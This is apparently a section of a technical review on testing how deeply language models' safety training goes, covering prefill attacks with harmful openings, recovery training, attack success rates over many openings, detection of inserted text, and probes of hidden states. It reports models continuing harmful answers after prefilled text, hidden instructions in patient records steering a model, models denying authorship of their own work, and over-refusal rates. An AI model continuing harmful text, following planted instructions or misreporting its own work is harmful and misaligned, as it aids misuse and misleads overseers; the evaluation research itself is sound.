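Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the outcome and never supplied an unsafe start, removed more than half of the failures. The original models already recovered from unsafe starts nearly half the time, much like the second version of the two-token example. Because a response could still end safely or harmfully after an unsafe start, there were recoveries for training to reinforce.

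These numbers are consistent with the theorem and are not evidence of recovery within an answer. The model still wrote the first words of its answer, so a habit of opening with a refusal could have been enough to make the answer safe. In a harsher test, Peng and colleagues replaced all of the reasoning and let the model write only the answer. The models with ordinary training still answered safely 70.3% and 73.5% of the time, but the same habit could also explain those results.

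Real models use the same weights at every position, so the assumption of separate parameters is false for them. Training that targets the opening can therefore also change the distribution at later positions. Young proves in an appendix that this incidental change is uncorrelated with expected harm beyond the horizon, but the result follows almost directly from the definition, since no token beyond the horizon can affect harm. The proof also averages over the model's own replies, whereas an evaluator wants to know about harmful openings that the model would rarely write.

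A reward that checks only the decision should give the reply after it essentially no gradient on average. Yet when Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be "comply", the trained models still wrote safer replies, so training made the replies safer without rewarding them. Better assessments written before the forced decision may have helped.

*Any-Depth Alignment* also suggests that safety training leaves models able to refuse even midway through a harmful reply, though they don't do so unprompted. Inserting what the paper calls safety tokens at that point makes aligned chat models reconsider and refuse.

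Young proposes a test that would settle much of this. An evaluator measures the KL divergence between the aligned model and its base at late positions in harmful answers, along with each model's probability of starting to recover at those positions. If positions had separate parameters, late divergence would be close to zero. The version with shared weights predicts some divergence but no more recovery than in the base model. If recovery is clearly higher than in the base model, standard training has produced some alignment beyond the opening tokens, which neither version predicts. The later divergence that Bach and colleagues found fits shared weights better, but they did not measure recovery at the same positions.

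The theory therefore gives good reason to expect standard training to be inefficient at producing alignment beyond the first few tokens. A particular model may still have acquired some, so each model has to be tested.

### A penalty for failing to recover

To give the later tokens a signal, Young adds a term to the training objective:

$$\mu \, E_{y \sim Q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - P_\theta(y_t \in R \mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

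Here $Q$ is a collection of harmful openings, and $R$ is a set of tokens that begin a recovery, such as "Sorry". The penalty applies at every position where the model is unlikely to produce a token from $R$. The weight $\mu$ sets the penalty's overall strength, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, reduces it at later positions. The openings now come from $Q$ instead of the model, so they don't disappear from training when the model learns to avoid them.

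Beyond the harm horizon, if the model can adjust each distribution freely, its best response to the penalty is to add $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of a recovery token. Suppose the base model gives such tokens a probability of 0.01 and $\mu$ is 4.6. Without any reduction by position, the probability rises to about 0.50 at every position. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is still 0.50 at the first position but only 0.05 at position 100. If the base probability is one in a million, reaching 0.50 requires adding 13.8 to the log-odds, which moves the model much further from its base.

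Young expects this to reduce fluency or knowledge somewhat, but the paper contains no experiments. Peng and colleagues found no such reduction on their tests of a related method, which supplies unsafe openings but rewards a safe final answer instead of particular tokens. Their Llama-based model scored slightly higher than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems (83.6% against 82.2%) and was more helpful on the harmless questions in XSTest (91.9% against 78.0%). The second gain probably comes largely from the other half of the method, which starts the responses to harmless requests with overcautious reasoning that the model has to overcome.

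Training worked best when half of the safety prompts came with unsafe openings. When every safety prompt had an unsafe opening, the model did not learn to start safely by itself. Supplying openings with safe reasoning worked worse than supplying none, presumably because the model could earn the reward by continuing them.

### What the theory implies for measurement

Young calls a model recoverable to depth $T$, at level $\epsilon$, if the probability of a recovery token is at least $\epsilon$ at every position up to $T$, for practically every opening in $Q$. This definition is more demanding than an average. A model that always recovers from half of the openings and never from the rest has an average recovery rate of 50%, but its $\epsilon$ is zero. An evaluator should therefore report recovery rates for the worst positions and the worst kinds of opening, as well as the mean.

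The probability of a recovery token is the same kind of measure as an opening-token score, taken later in the reply, and it has the same weaknesses. It helps show where recovery becomes likely, but the evaluator should also judge the model's complete reply.

Results also depend on $Q$. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that openings from other models miss many of the errors a model makes itself, and that those errors change as training proceeds. During training, a guard model labels the reasoning token by token. When it flags two tokens in a row, they cut the reasoning at the first unsafe token and store the unsafe part. The model later restarts from there and earns a reward only if its final answer is safe. They report better recovery than with fixed openings, especially under unfamiliar attacks.

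Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the unsafe reasoning matters less. Training a Qwen model on unsafe reasoning from a small Llama model worked about as well as using reasoning from a Qwen model. But their recovery test also took its openings from another model, so it could not reveal failures that occur only when the trained model continues from its own errors. The safest choice for an evaluation is to include openings from both the trained model and other models, and to report the results separately.

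*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains models from the beginnings of failed solutions, because models learn little more from problems they nearly always solve. To measure recovery, it cuts an incorrect solution to each of 131 math problems at every tenth of its length, from 10% to 90%, and samples 32 continuations from each cut. Safety tests could vary the length of harmful openings in the same way, which would show how quickly recovery declines as more of the answer is already written.

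## Testing whether a model recovers from an unsafe opening

In the worked example, models A and B look equally safe until a harmful answer has begun, when A usually completes it and B usually stops. A recovery test measures this difference in real models. The evaluator prefills the start of an unsafe answer, lets the model continue and checks whether the continuation is harmful. The test requires only an interface that accepts a partly written reply, not token probabilities or a base model.

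### How the test works

The evaluator starts with a set of harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. For a chosen length $k$, the evaluator fixes the first $k$ tokens of each answer as the start of the model's reply, samples the rest from the model, and has a judge label the part that the model wrote. If $x$ is a request and $h_{\le k}$ the first $k$ tokens of its harmful answer, the test estimates

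$$H(k) = E_{(x,h)}\big[P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid x, h_{\le k})\big].$$

A recovery curve plots $H(k)$ against $k$, starting at the ordinary harmful-response rate when $k = 0$. At $k = 1$, Model A's curve would jump to 90%, and Model B's to 3%.

The judge should label only the continuation, because the evaluator chose the opening and a judge who reads it may count it against a model that went on to refuse. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, gave their judges the request and the generated text but not the opening. A continuation that begins mid-sentence can be hard to interpret without the opening, so it helps to have people check a sample with the opening included.

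The harmful answers also need to be much longer than the largest $k$. If an answer has 60 tokens and the evaluator supplies 40 of them, the model has little left to add and may look safe for that reason alone. As with a position profile, the evaluator should use the same answers for every $k$.

Finally, the test needs a control with harmless requests, because a model that broke off every reply after a few words would have a perfect recovery curve. The evaluator can prefill the start of good answers to these requests and count how often the model breaks them off.

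### Recovery curves before and after training

Qi and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with their 330 harmful requests, then repeated it after training the model on what they call safety recovery examples.

| Tokens of harmful answer supplied | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful | After recovery training, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

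The original model's rate of harmful responses is close to zero when no opening is supplied. The first five tokens therefore account for most of the rise, and the next 35 add only 15 percentage points. One would expect this if the protection were mostly in the tokens that the evaluator replaced.

After a 40-token unsafe opening, 43% of the original model's continuations were not harmful. Some of these may be real recoveries, and others may be too vague or incoherent to help anyone. The harmful rate doesn't separate the two, so an evaluator should also report how many continuations clearly turn away from the request.

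The slight rise in the right-hand column is weak evidence that recovery gets harder as the unsafe opening gets longer. On 330 requests, the rise from 2.8% to 4.5% is an increase from about 9 harmful continuations to about 15. The published margins of 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points are standard deviations over three runs on the same requests, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

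### What recovery training does

Each of the 256 recovery examples has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Half the time, the model learns to write the refusal straight after the request, as in ordinary safety training. Otherwise, it learns to write the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, without any transition between them, where $k$ is drawn uniformly from 1 to 100.

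The training minimises

$$\alpha\, E\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1 - \alpha)\, E\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term rewards the refusal but not the harmful tokens before it, so the model does not learn to write those tokens. In the second term, $x'$ is a harmless instruction and $y'$ is the original model's reply to it. Training on these pairs discourages the model from changing its ordinary behaviour. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. The model's win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5% after this training.

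*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), a later comparison of training methods, supports the main result. It found that adding recovery examples made models much more robust to harmful openings, and that models trained without them tended to become more vulnerable as the opening grew longer. In its experiments, DPO was less effective than supervised fine-tuning on safe replies at producing refusals after such openings. Giving extra weight to the tokens that mark the turn to a refusal, such as "cannot", helped further.

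### Reducing the curve to one number

A single number makes it easier to compare many models. One natural choice is the average height of the curve between the shortest and longest openings tested, with straight lines joining the measured points. For the original Llama model, the average heights of the three segments are 46.8%, 53.8% and 56.55%, and the segments are 5, 10 and 20 tokens wide. The average is

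$$\frac{5 \times 46.8 + 10 \times 53.8 + 20 \times 56.55}{35} = 54.4\%.$$

The same calculation gives 3.6% after recovery training. A simple average of the four measurements puts more weight on the short openings and would give 51.7% before training and 3.4% after.

The average can hide a complete loss of protection beyond a certain length. A model that always recovered from openings of up to 35 tokens and never from longer ones would have an average failure rate of about 14% over this range, lower than that of a model that failed 20% of the time at every length. Reports should therefore show the curve alongside the average.

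The reported result also needs to include the range of opening lengths tested, because the average depends on it. Suppose a model's harmful rate matched the trained Llama's up to 40 tokens and then rose steadily to 45% at 500 tokens. Its average would be 3.6% over 5 to 40 tokens and 23% over 5 to 500. In the training that Qi and colleagues used, 70% of the safety examples had openings of 40 tokens or fewer, including those with no opening, and none had more than 100. A test that stops at 40 tokens therefore covers only lengths well within the range used in training.

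### Much longer openings

*Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025) extended the test to openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Few models write harmful answers that long, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then supplied the first part of each answer to various chat models, including two that had received recovery training.

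With unsafe openings of 500 tokens, the ordinary chat version of Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time on four sets of harmful requests. The recovery-trained version refused 47.0% of the time on the set that Qi and colleagues used and between 56.0% and 61.3% on the other three. The paper's overall figure of about 40% at this length is lower, presumably because the Llama-2-7B version did worse. Recovery training still helped with openings five times longer than any used in training, but refusal rates were far below the near-perfect rates on short openings.

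Models without this training often failed to refuse after much shorter openings. On AdvBench, a 25-token unsafe opening cut several models' refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper describes as strongly aligned at depth, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token opening.

The study detected these refusals by searching the next 50 tokens of each continuation for stock phrases such as "I cannot". This method has the usual weaknesses of an opening-token score and also misses any refusal that comes later.

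These errors could favour recovery-trained models, because they are trained to stop with a stock refusal, which is what the search detects. A gap between roughly 1% and 50% is probably too large for the phrase list to explain. But the refusal rates can't be subtracted from 100% to give the rates of harmful continuations, and they shouldn't be plotted on the same curve as the results from Qi and colleagues. Having a judge read the full continuations would fix this, but it would take more computation and the judge would make errors of its own.

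A recovery curve also applies only to the exact version of the model tested. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

The effect of recovery training on over-refusal seems to vary by model. On XSTest, the recovery-trained Gemma refused 12.8% of harmless questions, compared with 14.0% for the original. For Llama-2, the paper reports that robustness and over-refusal both increased. XSTest does not supply the start of an answer, so neither result measures how often these models would interrupt a harmless answer already under way.

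### Why an opening has such a strong hold

A model may have a low recovery rate because it tends to continue the text it has begun, which Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. This is a simpler explanation than the opening disabling some safety mechanism inside the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested it by blocking the early part of the response from drawing on the prefilled opening through attention, the operation by which a model uses earlier tokens. In a base model with no safety training, this cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other text left it at 64%.

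An unsafe opening therefore influences a model without safety training about as strongly. A recovery test measures how well safety training overcomes the tendency to continue that opening, so a model may fail the test even if no safety mechanism has been switched off.

The same paper tested where in the response refusal can return. Restoring an internal signal of harmfulness throughout the response brought the refusal rate back to 41%. Restoring it only in the first half worked equally well (42%), while restoring it only in the second half brought the rate to 6%, even at double strength. Restoring it only at the very start brought the rate to 9%. The outcome was apparently settled early in the response, but over more than the first few tokens, so an evaluator who read only the words right after the opening could easily miss a recovery.

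### Many openings for each request

A curve built from one harmful answer per request shows how a model behaves on average, but someone trying to misuse the model could try several openings and keep whichever worked. Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, measured this on 50 open-weight models. They used 23 kinds of opening with five variants of each, or 115 attempts per request. Their main test set has 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

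The any-attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded. The best-attack success rate is the highest share achieved by any one of the 23 kinds of opening, counting a request as a success if at least one of that kind's five variants succeeded.

A small example with four requests and three kinds of opening shows how far apart the two can be.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
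|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | Harmful | Harmful | Safe | Safe |
| Opening B | Safe | Safe | Harmful | Safe |
| Opening C | Safe | Harmful | Safe | Harmful |

Openings A and C each succeed on two of the four requests, so the best-attack rate is 50%. For each request, at least one opening succeeds, so the any-attack rate is 100%.

With this many attempts, even rare failures add up. If a model had a 1% chance of a harmful reply on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one in 115 would be

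$$1 - 0.99^{115} = 0.69.$$

Struppek and colleagues compared that 69% with a matched baseline, because comparing it with the result of asking once would greatly exaggerate the effect of the openings. They sent each request 115 times with no opening and computed both rates in the same way. For the best-attack rate, they divided these replies into 23 groups of five and took the group with the highest success rate.

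Some results look different when compared with the baseline, in which requests have no opening. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of requests. Its any-attack rate with openings was close to 100%, so the openings added at most 17 percentage points. Kimi-K2-Thinking, another open-weight model, seldom gave a harmful reply in the baseline but also came close to 100% with openings, so the openings account for most of its any-attack rate.

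The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies would give a perfectly safe model an any-attack rate of 69%. Struppek and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring every reply with two safety models and keeping the lower score. One model rates, from 0 to 5, how much the reply would help with the harmful activity, and a reply needs at least 4 to count as a successful attack. The other only labels replies as harmful or not. If both had a 1% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, the false any-attack rate would fall to about 1%. In practice, judges often make the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller. A manual check found a few errors in both directions, but the researchers did not think these affected the overall trends.

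Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most robust of the recent large models, had the widest gap between the two rates. The most effective single kind of opening succeeded on about 32% of requests, but for 75% of requests, at least one opening succeeded. For the other five large models that the paper highlights, the most effective kind succeeded on between 74% and over 90% of requests. Some of these models write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers counted harmful reasoning as a successful attack even when the model refused in its final answer. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones in the same family.

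Results also depended heavily on the kind of opening. Averaged over six models, one kind succeeded on 73.7% of requests and another on 19.6%. A recovery curve based on a single source of openings could therefore make the same model look either robust or very weak. The any-attack rate is a good estimate of what a determined person could obtain, but it grows with the number of attempts and is a poor measure of how deep a model's alignment goes. A better way to measure depth would be to plot a separate curve for each kind of opening, with one attempt per request, and report the worst curve along with the average.

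### Training for the test

A model trained on recovery examples has practised switching to a refusal after the start of a harmful answer, which is what the test measures. A good recovery curve may therefore show only that the model has learned this particular test.

Qi and colleagues' other results suggest that their model learned something broader, though the gain was uneven. Recovery training cut the harmful rate by 93% when the unsafe opening was five tokens long. When they varied the sampling settings to make unusual replies more likely, the attack success rate on the same requests fell by 79%, from 54.9% to 11.3%. Against an attack that optimises a string of text added to the request, it fell by half, from 36.5% to 18.4%. *Any-Depth Alignment* found no benefit against a method that automatically rewrites the prompt, where the recovery-trained Gemma failed 94% of the time and the original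 92%.

Lyu and colleagues made a closer comparison by varying where the unsafe text appears. They took an ordinary refusal, cut it at a random point, added the first tokens of a harmful answer there and let the model continue. The prefilling test is the special case where the cut comes before the first word. They trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data and ran both tests on each.

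| Training examples | Unsafe text at the start: 25 / 100 tokens | Unsafe text inside a refusal: 25 / 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| Recovery from an unsafe start | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| Recovery from unsafe text inside a refusal | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

Most surprisingly, the version trained on ordinary refusals (top row) did no better when the unsafe text followed part of a refusal than when it came first. In a separate test on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B chat models, as few as 10 unsafe tokens inside a refusal were often enough to redirect the reply.

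Recovery training helped a lot in both tests, but less when the unsafe text came partway through. An evaluator who ran only the standard test with 25 tokens would report a harmful rate of 3.8% and miss the 18.4% rate in the other test. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

The second and third versions each did best on the test that matched their own training. On Gemma, the third version was clearly worse than the second on the standard test (13.8% against 7.1% at 25 tokens). All the recovery training in this experiment used unsafe passages of exactly 50 tokens, and both trained versions of Llama did much worse on the standard test at 100 tokens. These results support testing every model on at least one kind of unsafe passage that its training did not include, and varying both where the passage begins and how long it is.

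Inserting unsafe text into a refusal is still artificial because the text changes direction abruptly. A model that drifts into harmful content by itself would probably do so more gradually, for example by offering a "general overview" that becomes too specific. A more realistic test would sample many ordinary replies, find those that turn harmful partway through, and restart the model from that point, but a well-aligned model might produce very few such replies.

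Sampling can also miss harmful continuations that a model still ranks fairly high. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows that after recovery training, harmful continuations can remain among the next tokens a model ranks below its top choices, which ordinary sampling seldom picks. Reports should therefore state the sampling settings used to produce a recovery curve.

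### Models that detect inserted text

Most recovery tests, including those of Qi and colleagues and *Any-Depth Alignment*, use openings that the tested model didn't write. If the model can detect this, it may reject an opening that it would have continued if it had written the words itself. The test would then overstate the model's safety.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used low-stakes choices, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, because a model that rejects harmful text may simply be refusing, which would confuse the results. They started with 1,527 questions and kept those that a model answered the same way across all seven rewordings. Eight models had enough stable preferences to include.

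They then inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice. They placed it in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its answer, or in a complete earlier turn of the conversation. They measured two things:

- Detection is whether the model, when asked afterwards, correctly labels the text as inserted.
- Resistance is whether the model's final answer moves away from the position in the inserted text, whether or not it flags the text.

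The 9–35% detection rate given earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from this experiment and varied with the location of the inserted text. The model never flagged a passage it had written itself. Detection was highest for inserted reasoning, where the model also resisted 48.6% of the time. Combining the published figures for that case gives the following approximate breakdown.

| Inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 | Resisted | Followed the inserted text |
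|---|---|---|
| Labelled the text as inserted | 24% | 11% |
| Labelled the text as its own | 25% | 40% |

In about half of the cases where the model resisted the inserted text, it hadn't detected the insertion. When the inserted text was the start of the answer, which is closest to a recovery test, the model more often labelled the text as inserted but followed it anyway (28% of cases) than resisted it without detecting it (12%). Across all the models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08, so an evaluator can't use one as a stand-in for the other.

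Detection and resistance also depend on different cues. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference. When it did, the odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32 times higher, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often return to their usual behaviour without explicitly identifying the text as foreign.

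In a recovery test, a model that resists an unsafe opening because the content conflicts with its training is behaving as the evaluator hopes, even if it also detects that the opening was inserted. A model that resists only because the style looks wrong is more worrying, since it would not have those stylistic cues when it drifts into a harmful answer in its own words.

Detection rates also depend on how the evaluator asks. The question allowed only a one-word answer with no reasoning, which probably underestimates models' ability to detect inserted text. With the strongest prompting tested, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. Warning models in advance that text might have been inserted also raised detection, but it led to more false alarms. When models were asked only to continue a conversation, they almost never mentioned a replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever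 did. A lack of comments about inserted text is therefore poor evidence that a model can't detect it.

In a more realistic test, the researchers gave models transcripts in which earlier turns described seriously misaligned actions. Opus 4.5 denied writing those turns 88% of the time. The researchers had no transcripts in which the model had really behaved that way to use as a control, so the model might simply deny writing any text that reflects badly on it, including its own. On programming tasks, Opus 4.6 similarly denied writing most of its own successful work, along with everyone else's.

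Some of the cues come from the evaluation software. In one experiment, the software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written the text, and removing them changed the detection rates substantially. Evaluators should inspect the raw text that reaches the model, not only the version on their screens.

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately and making inserted text more realistic. This is another reason for recovery tests to include openings that the tested model produced itself, for instance in its rare failures under repeated sampling. Testers could also ask the model, after a sample of the continuations, whether the opening was inserted. The answers would show whether recoveries are concentrated in cases where the model labels the opening as inserted. The question has to come after the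 continuation because asking it first could change the behaviour being tested.

### Who can still run the test

Anyone can prefill an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model controls the text it continues. Closed models can be prefilled only if the interface allows it, which is becoming less common. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to developers for controlling the format of a reply and keeping the model in character.

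Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog entry for an agent-building tool, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling, whether accessed through Anthropic, Amazon or Google. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that prefilling can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October. Anthropic is also retiring older models, and the notes list Claude Sonnet 4.5 as scheduled for retirement on 30 November 2026.

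Support for prefilling differs by model as well as by company. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted it through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. An evaluator should confirm that the model continues the supplied text, since some software handles an unsupported prefill without reporting an error. Agno, for example, now adds a user message after an unsupported prefill, so the model starts a new turn instead of continuing the text.

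That difference would invalidate a recovery test, because a new turn gives the model another chance to open with a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that the ordinary Gemma-2-9B chat model refused at most 1.3% of the time when it continued from 500 tokens of harmful text, but between 79% and 94% of the time when the tokens that mark the start of a new reply were inserted after that text. Placing the unsafe text in an earlier turn, which more interfaces allow, is therefore not a substitute for prefilling and will tend to make recovery look much better.

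Newer Claude models also limit some edits to earlier turns. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, rejects a request that includes the model's earlier reasoning if the developer has changed a message that came before that reasoning. These restrictions make one route to harmful answers harder to use, but they also prevent outsiders without special access from measuring whether the model would recover from an unsafe opening.

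## Reading the model's hidden states

A recovery test shows whether a model continues an unsafe opening, but not why. The model may not have detected that the text was harmful, or it may have detected the harm and continued anyway. An evaluator with the model's weights can look for evidence of which happened in the hidden states, the numbers that the network computes as it produces each new token.

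### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model is a stack of layers. At every token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next layer. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, and each of its hidden states has 5,376 numbers. The final hidden state determines the next-token probabilities. The earlier ones carry information about the text so far, which may or may not affect what the model writes.

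A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

A simpler method needs no training. The evaluator averages the hidden states for a set $H$ of harmful requests, does the same for a set $B$ of harmless ones, and subtracts:

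$$v = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

A probe gives a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new request is scored by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found such a direction for refusal. Removing it from the hidden states stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A probe shows only that a hidden state contains some information. Adding a direction while the model runs, which is called steering, tests whether changing that information changes the output.

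### What makes a probe fair

The labels need the most care. Suppose a model refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests and 4 of 100 harmless ones. A probe that detected only whether the model will refuse would label 96% of the requests correctly as harmful or harmless. To tell whether the probe detects harmfulness or refusal, the evaluator needs enough harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

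The choice of layer and token position can completely change what a probe detects. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two directions nearly coincided around layer 12 but were almost at right angles by layer 27, so a probe at layer 12 would have trouble distinguishing harmfulness from refusal. Evaluators usually try many layers and positions. They should choose among them using data separate from the test set, because a layer or position chosen for its test score will look better than it is.

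Another reason held-out data are essential is that a linear probe with 600 training examples and 5,376 numbers for each can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones. The held-out requests should also come from different sources than the training requests. Chua and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench and their harmless ones from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, which differ in style and subject as well as in harm.

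A text-only control shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from differences in wording. The evaluator trains a classifier on only the text of the same examples, with the same labels. If this classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has computed anything about harm.

A probe meant to detect harm can instead detect the identity of a single token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) read a harm direction at the last token of each instruction, and in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token explained the readings. If harmful instructions in a dataset mostly end in a full stop and harmless ones in a question mark, a probe at that position can do well by detecting punctuation. Some information remained after the researchers corrected for the last token, as readings from pairs of models with the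 same training still had an average correlation of 0.74 across 21 training recipes.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later. They located one cluster of harmful instructions that the model refused and another of harmless ones that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to, meaning harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

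| | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

The model's hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, but a few tokens later they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply.

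Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions represented different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each harmless instruction with a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and required the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

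The first result is good evidence, because the model gave an affirmative answer where a general push towards refusing would have favoured a negative one. The second is weaker, because a refusal direction might promote the word "No" regardless of the model's assessment of harm. In a discussion under the LessWrong summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers agreed that the direction may shallowly elicit refusal tokens and may not represent a decision to decline.

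On a Qwen2 model, a detector based on the harm clusters caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, which reads only the text, caught 17.8%. But some attacks also suppress the harm signal. Of three successful attacks that Chua and colleagues examined, one suppressed only refusal, another suppressed only the harm signal, and the third suppressed both.

In all three cases, the harm signal was present once the model began its harmful response, though it was weaker for the third attack. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. A more cautious reading is that the hidden states reflect the subject of the text. They computed the harm direction by comparing harmful responses with benign ones, so almost any harmful text should score highly on it.

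They also trained models so that the harm and refusal directions became active together in both the prompt and the response. Average attack success on Llama-3.1-8B fell by a factor of 4.67. The training also included ordinary refusal examples, which may account for part of the drop, but the result suggests that training can supply the missing link between recognising harm and refusing.

### Twenty unsafe medical requests

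Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (November 2026) followed the two signals token by token in a small medical study, *What the model knows but does not say*. They gave 20 unsafe clinical requests, such as one to fabricate trial data, and 20 benign clinical questions to Gemma-3-27B. The model refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with 6.

The study used a verbalizer rather than a linear probe to read the hidden states. This second model turned the hidden state at each token into a short description in plain language. Its developers had trained it together with a third model that reconstructed the hidden state from the description alone. A judge model without access to the request then labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

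While Gemma was processing the prompt, a safety concern appeared in its hidden states for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and all six it later answered, but for none of the 20 benign questions. Explicit refusal appeared at this stage for only 5 of the 14 refused requests, but for all 14 once Gemma was generating its response. For the six requests it answered, no refusal appeared at any point in the response.

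This fits the separation Zhao and colleagues found, but the samples are very small. The 95% confidence interval for 11 of 14 is about 52% to 92%, and zero false alarms in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Six cases are too few to estimate reliably how often a model notices a problem and answers anyway. The unsafe requests were also blatant, and Hauke and colleagues expect the signal to give false alarms on harmless but sensitive medical material.

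The descriptions may partly reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than the contents of Gemma's hidden states. A judge reading only the requests would probably have flagged most of them too, but the experiment did not include this control. Comparing the refused requests with the answered ones is more informative, because the same concern preceded both refusals and answers.

The method worked unevenly in another experiment from the study, in which Hauke and colleagues hid instructions in patient records to manipulate the model's answers. When the instructions made the model leave out diagnoses, the judge detected 49 of 50 cases from the hidden states and 2 of 50 from the answers. One way of making the model recommend a particular drug worked in all 50 cases, but the judge detected only 7 from the hidden states and none from the answers.

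### Reading partway through a response

*Any-Depth Alignment* looked for the harm signal deep inside harmful responses. Partway through a response, the researchers re-inserted the assistant header (the formatting tokens that mark the start of a model's reply) and read the hidden state there. They could then discard the header and let the model continue the response.

Each model had its own logistic-regression probe, trained on hidden states from 20,000 benign and 10,000 harmful responses. Each response was cut to 500 tokens, and its hidden state was read every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples. On separate conversations, the probes were more than 99.5% accurate in every model family tested, compared with about 67% for always answering "benign". The probes still flagged nearly all harmful text at 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the longest training text.

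The last generated token was much less useful for probing. Probes there did worse at every layer, and the harmful and benign states became more mixed as the response went on. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) also reports that harmful and benign responses become harder to separate during generation. Chua and colleagues found a signal in ordinary response tokens, but they averaged over the first 32, which may recover information that any single token lacks.

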